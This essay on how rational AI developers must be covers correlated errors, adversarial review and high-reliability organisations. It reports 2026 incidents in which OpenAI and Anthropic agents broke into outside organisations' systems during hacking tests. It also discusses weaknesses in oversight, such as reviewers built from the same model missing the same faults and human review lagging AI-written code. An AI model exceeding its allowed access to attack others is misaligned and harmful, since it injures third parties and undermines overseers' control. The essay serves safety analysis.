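Commenters first tried to define sanity. One distinguished how well a person reasons at her best, how well she reasons on average, how rare and how bad her lapses are, and how many kinds of situation she reasons well in, all of which could vary separately. Another suggested that lapses might matter most, since someone who is perfectly rational 99% of the time but has fits of rage could be more dangerous than a steadier colleague who is slightly less rational on average.

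For example, suppose a manager must make one decision a day for 100 days, and any of them would be ruinous if wrong. If she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting each one wrong, her chance of ruin is about 10%. A more gifted manager gets only 1 in 10,000 wrong on a normal day, but on five days she is exhausted or furious and gets 1 in 20 wrong. Her chance of ruin is about 23%, even though she makes a tenth as many mistakes as her colleague on the other 95 days.

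A team can offset such lapses if its members don't all have them at once, so it matters whether their mistakes are independent. One commenter described how publishers estimate the number of errors left in a book by giving it to two proofreaders. Suppose one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The second reader caught 12 of the first reader's 20, or 60%, so his 15 are probably about 60% of all the errors, for a total of about 25. Together they have found 23, so about two remain. If both readers tend to overlook the same kind of error, more than two remain, and the publisher can't tell this from their lists.

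Another commenter quoted Hatton's *Are N average software versions better than 1 good version?* (1997), which concerns systems where several teams write separate programs for the same job and the programs vote on the answer. An earlier experiment had found that programmers working separately tend to make some of the same mistakes. Hatton concluded that several versions still did significantly better than one good one, though the benefit was smaller than if their errors were independent.

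The commenters suggested several ways to organise a safety team. At least one group writing software for NASA employed testers who had a partly adversarial relationship with its engineers. Cryptographers choose standard codes by inviting dozens of teams to submit designs and attack each other's. An AI project could assign one team to prove that a design was feasible and another to prove that it wasn't, then have them swap. It could also keep the people who judged feasibility from going on to build the AI, so that they wouldn't get a job by giving a favourable verdict.

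Dai thought all this made the problem harder, because each suggestion multiplies the resources a careful project needs and slows it down compared with people who don't care about safety. In *Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)*, he observed that he tended to be most optimistic about the technologies he knew least about. He expected other people to have biases too, and doubted that averaging their opinions would help much, because shared biases don't cancel out.

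A reply to that post showed that pooled opinions can still be good for rejecting plans. Suppose only one of 10,000 possible strategies is best, and three critics each draw up a shortlist of ten that includes it. They will usually disagree about which strategy to put first. But their lists contain at most 28 different strategies, so if someone proposes a bad one, all three will almost certainly reject it. Deciding whether to stop may therefore require less agreement than deciding what to do instead. Dai's worry still applies if the critics all make the same mistake.

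The same disagreement came up in an October 2013 discussion, transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). Yudkowsky complained that, unlike computer security experts, people who invented schemes for safe AI didn't try to break their own designs. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, replied that "fields often have this skill where the individuals don't". Yudkowsky agreed that researchers have an incentive to criticise other people's theories. Karnofsky suspected that people were careless about AI safety mainly because they didn't yet take it seriously, and that they would improve once it became a respected field.

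Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, thought Yudkowsky's argument was circular because all his examples of people lacking this skill came from the one subject whose importance was in dispute. Amodei asked for an example from another field and didn't get one. Yudkowsky said he trusted his observation more than any explanation of it. Karnofsky's position is more useful, because a company can introduce rules and incentives for criticism much more easily than it can find people who enjoy refuting their own ideas.

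### Organisations that handle dangerous technology

Sociologists have long argued over how far good organisation can prevent accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. In these technologies, parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested it had closed. The operators, reasoning sensibly from what they could see, cut back the emergency cooling water. Perrow thought extra safety devices could even make matters worse, because they add parts that can interact.

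Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and colleagues at Berkeley studied organisations that do dangerous work with remarkably few accidents, which they called high-reliability organisations. On an aircraft carrier, for example, even the most junior sailor on the flight deck can halt a landing if he sees a hazard. Crews train constantly, have overlapping duties and treat small errors as warnings. None of this requires exceptional people, and carriers replace much of their crew every few years.

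In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the American military's handling of nuclear weapons. He found that the record of close calls fitted Perrow's theory better. Some of those close calls involved systems that were supposed to prevent accidents.

AI developers can copy the sailor's authority to call a halt, but they would struggle to match his experience. A carrier's crew lands the same few types of aircraft thousands of times, while an AI company releases a new model every few months, and each can do things that earlier ones couldn't. AI development also seems close to Perrow's description when thousands of agents exchange messages and act faster than people can read their logs. Good judgement by each employee would help in such conditions, but it could not be enough by itself.

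### The incidents and pauses of 2026

During a test of hacking ability in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's own account, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack ran from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed breaches that had occurred, some as early as April, during its own badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

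Both companies then slowed down. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in some of its training and a longer delay to its largest planned training run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training. In September, OpenAI dropped a release planned for October, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. That month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, as Yeni Şafak reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*.

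These events count against the most cynical view of AI companies, since the companies published embarrassing findings and gave up some time and money. They also fit Karnofsky's 2013 expectation that people would become more careful once they recognised a danger. In that conversation Yudkowsky said he would be much more optimistic if AI caused a series of gradually worsening disasters that people could plot on a chart, but he didn't expect one. The incidents of 2026 look like the beginning of such a series, though nobody can know whether the next step will also be gradual.

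But the companies acted only after their systems had attacked someone. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to trace it to its own agents, and some of Anthropic's breaches went undisclosed for months. If the harm had been irreversible, the pause would have come too late. The most important judgement for safety is being willing to stop on weaker evidence, before anything has gone wrong, and a pause after an accident is poor evidence of that willingness.

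Outsiders also can't infer from the incidents how rational the developers were. Whether a team has an accident, even over several years, depends on luck as well as care. Outsiders see only the incidents that someone detected and disclosed, and they seldom hear about models that a company decided not to train. They have no comparison group of otherwise similar companies whose staff reason better. The pauses were also fairly short, so they don't show what a company would do if stopping for a year meant losing to a rival.

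Outside evaluators are a sensible response to myside bias, because they have less reason to believe that a model is safe before they test it. How much they help depends on details that a pledge leaves open. Suppose a company's staff miss 10% of serious faults, and so do the evaluators. If their errors are independent, both will miss only 1% of faults, but if they use the same tests and overlook the same things, both could miss as many as 10%. The evaluators also need the equivalent of the sailor's power to halt a landing, because if they can only advise, people with a preferred answer still make the final decision.

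### When AI does much of the developing

AI is doing a growing share of the work that people might get wrong. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic noted that it had used its own models to make the ratings behind the estimate. Such ratings are useful for following a trend, but they need an independent check before anyone relies on the exact figure.

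The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic can no longer review code as fast as Claude produces it, and that the company compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when only part of it speeds up. If writing a program takes 80 hours and reviewing it takes 20, an AI that writes ten times as fast cuts the total from 100 hours to 28, and review's share of the time rises from 20% to 71%. Even if writing took no time, the whole job would go only five times as fast.

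A company in a race will therefore be tempted to review less or to let AI do the reviewing. AI reviewers don't get tired or have a financial stake in the company, which removes some causes of human lapses. But a reviewer built from the same model as the programmer tends to overlook the same errors. Repeating the review would help with mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next, which Hägele and colleagues found to be a growing share of models' errors on long tasks, but not with mistakes the model makes every time.

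Asking how rational developers must be then also means asking how rational the AI must be. If a model designs experiments and interprets their results, its inconsistent probabilities and preferences affect what the company believes about its next model. People would still have to decide what to work on and when to stop. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes this as one of three futures Anthropic has sketched, in which efficiency keeps growing but humans keep control of the direction. In another, AI takes over its own improvement completely, and the decision to let it do so would be the last important human judgement.

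The Next Web reports that Anthropic has also called for a verifiable way to slow or pause frontier development worldwide. This would make safety less dependent on any one company's judgement, because a company that wrongly thought its system was safe could no longer go ahead by itself. It would also make the judgement of whoever ran the mechanism much more important.

Companies can already measure some of this by planting known faults in code their model wrote and giving it to human reviewers, the same model, and another developer's model. If the reviewers miss different faults, combining them is worth the time. If they all miss the same ones, the company has found a weakness that neither more reviewers nor more intelligent ones of the same kind will fix.
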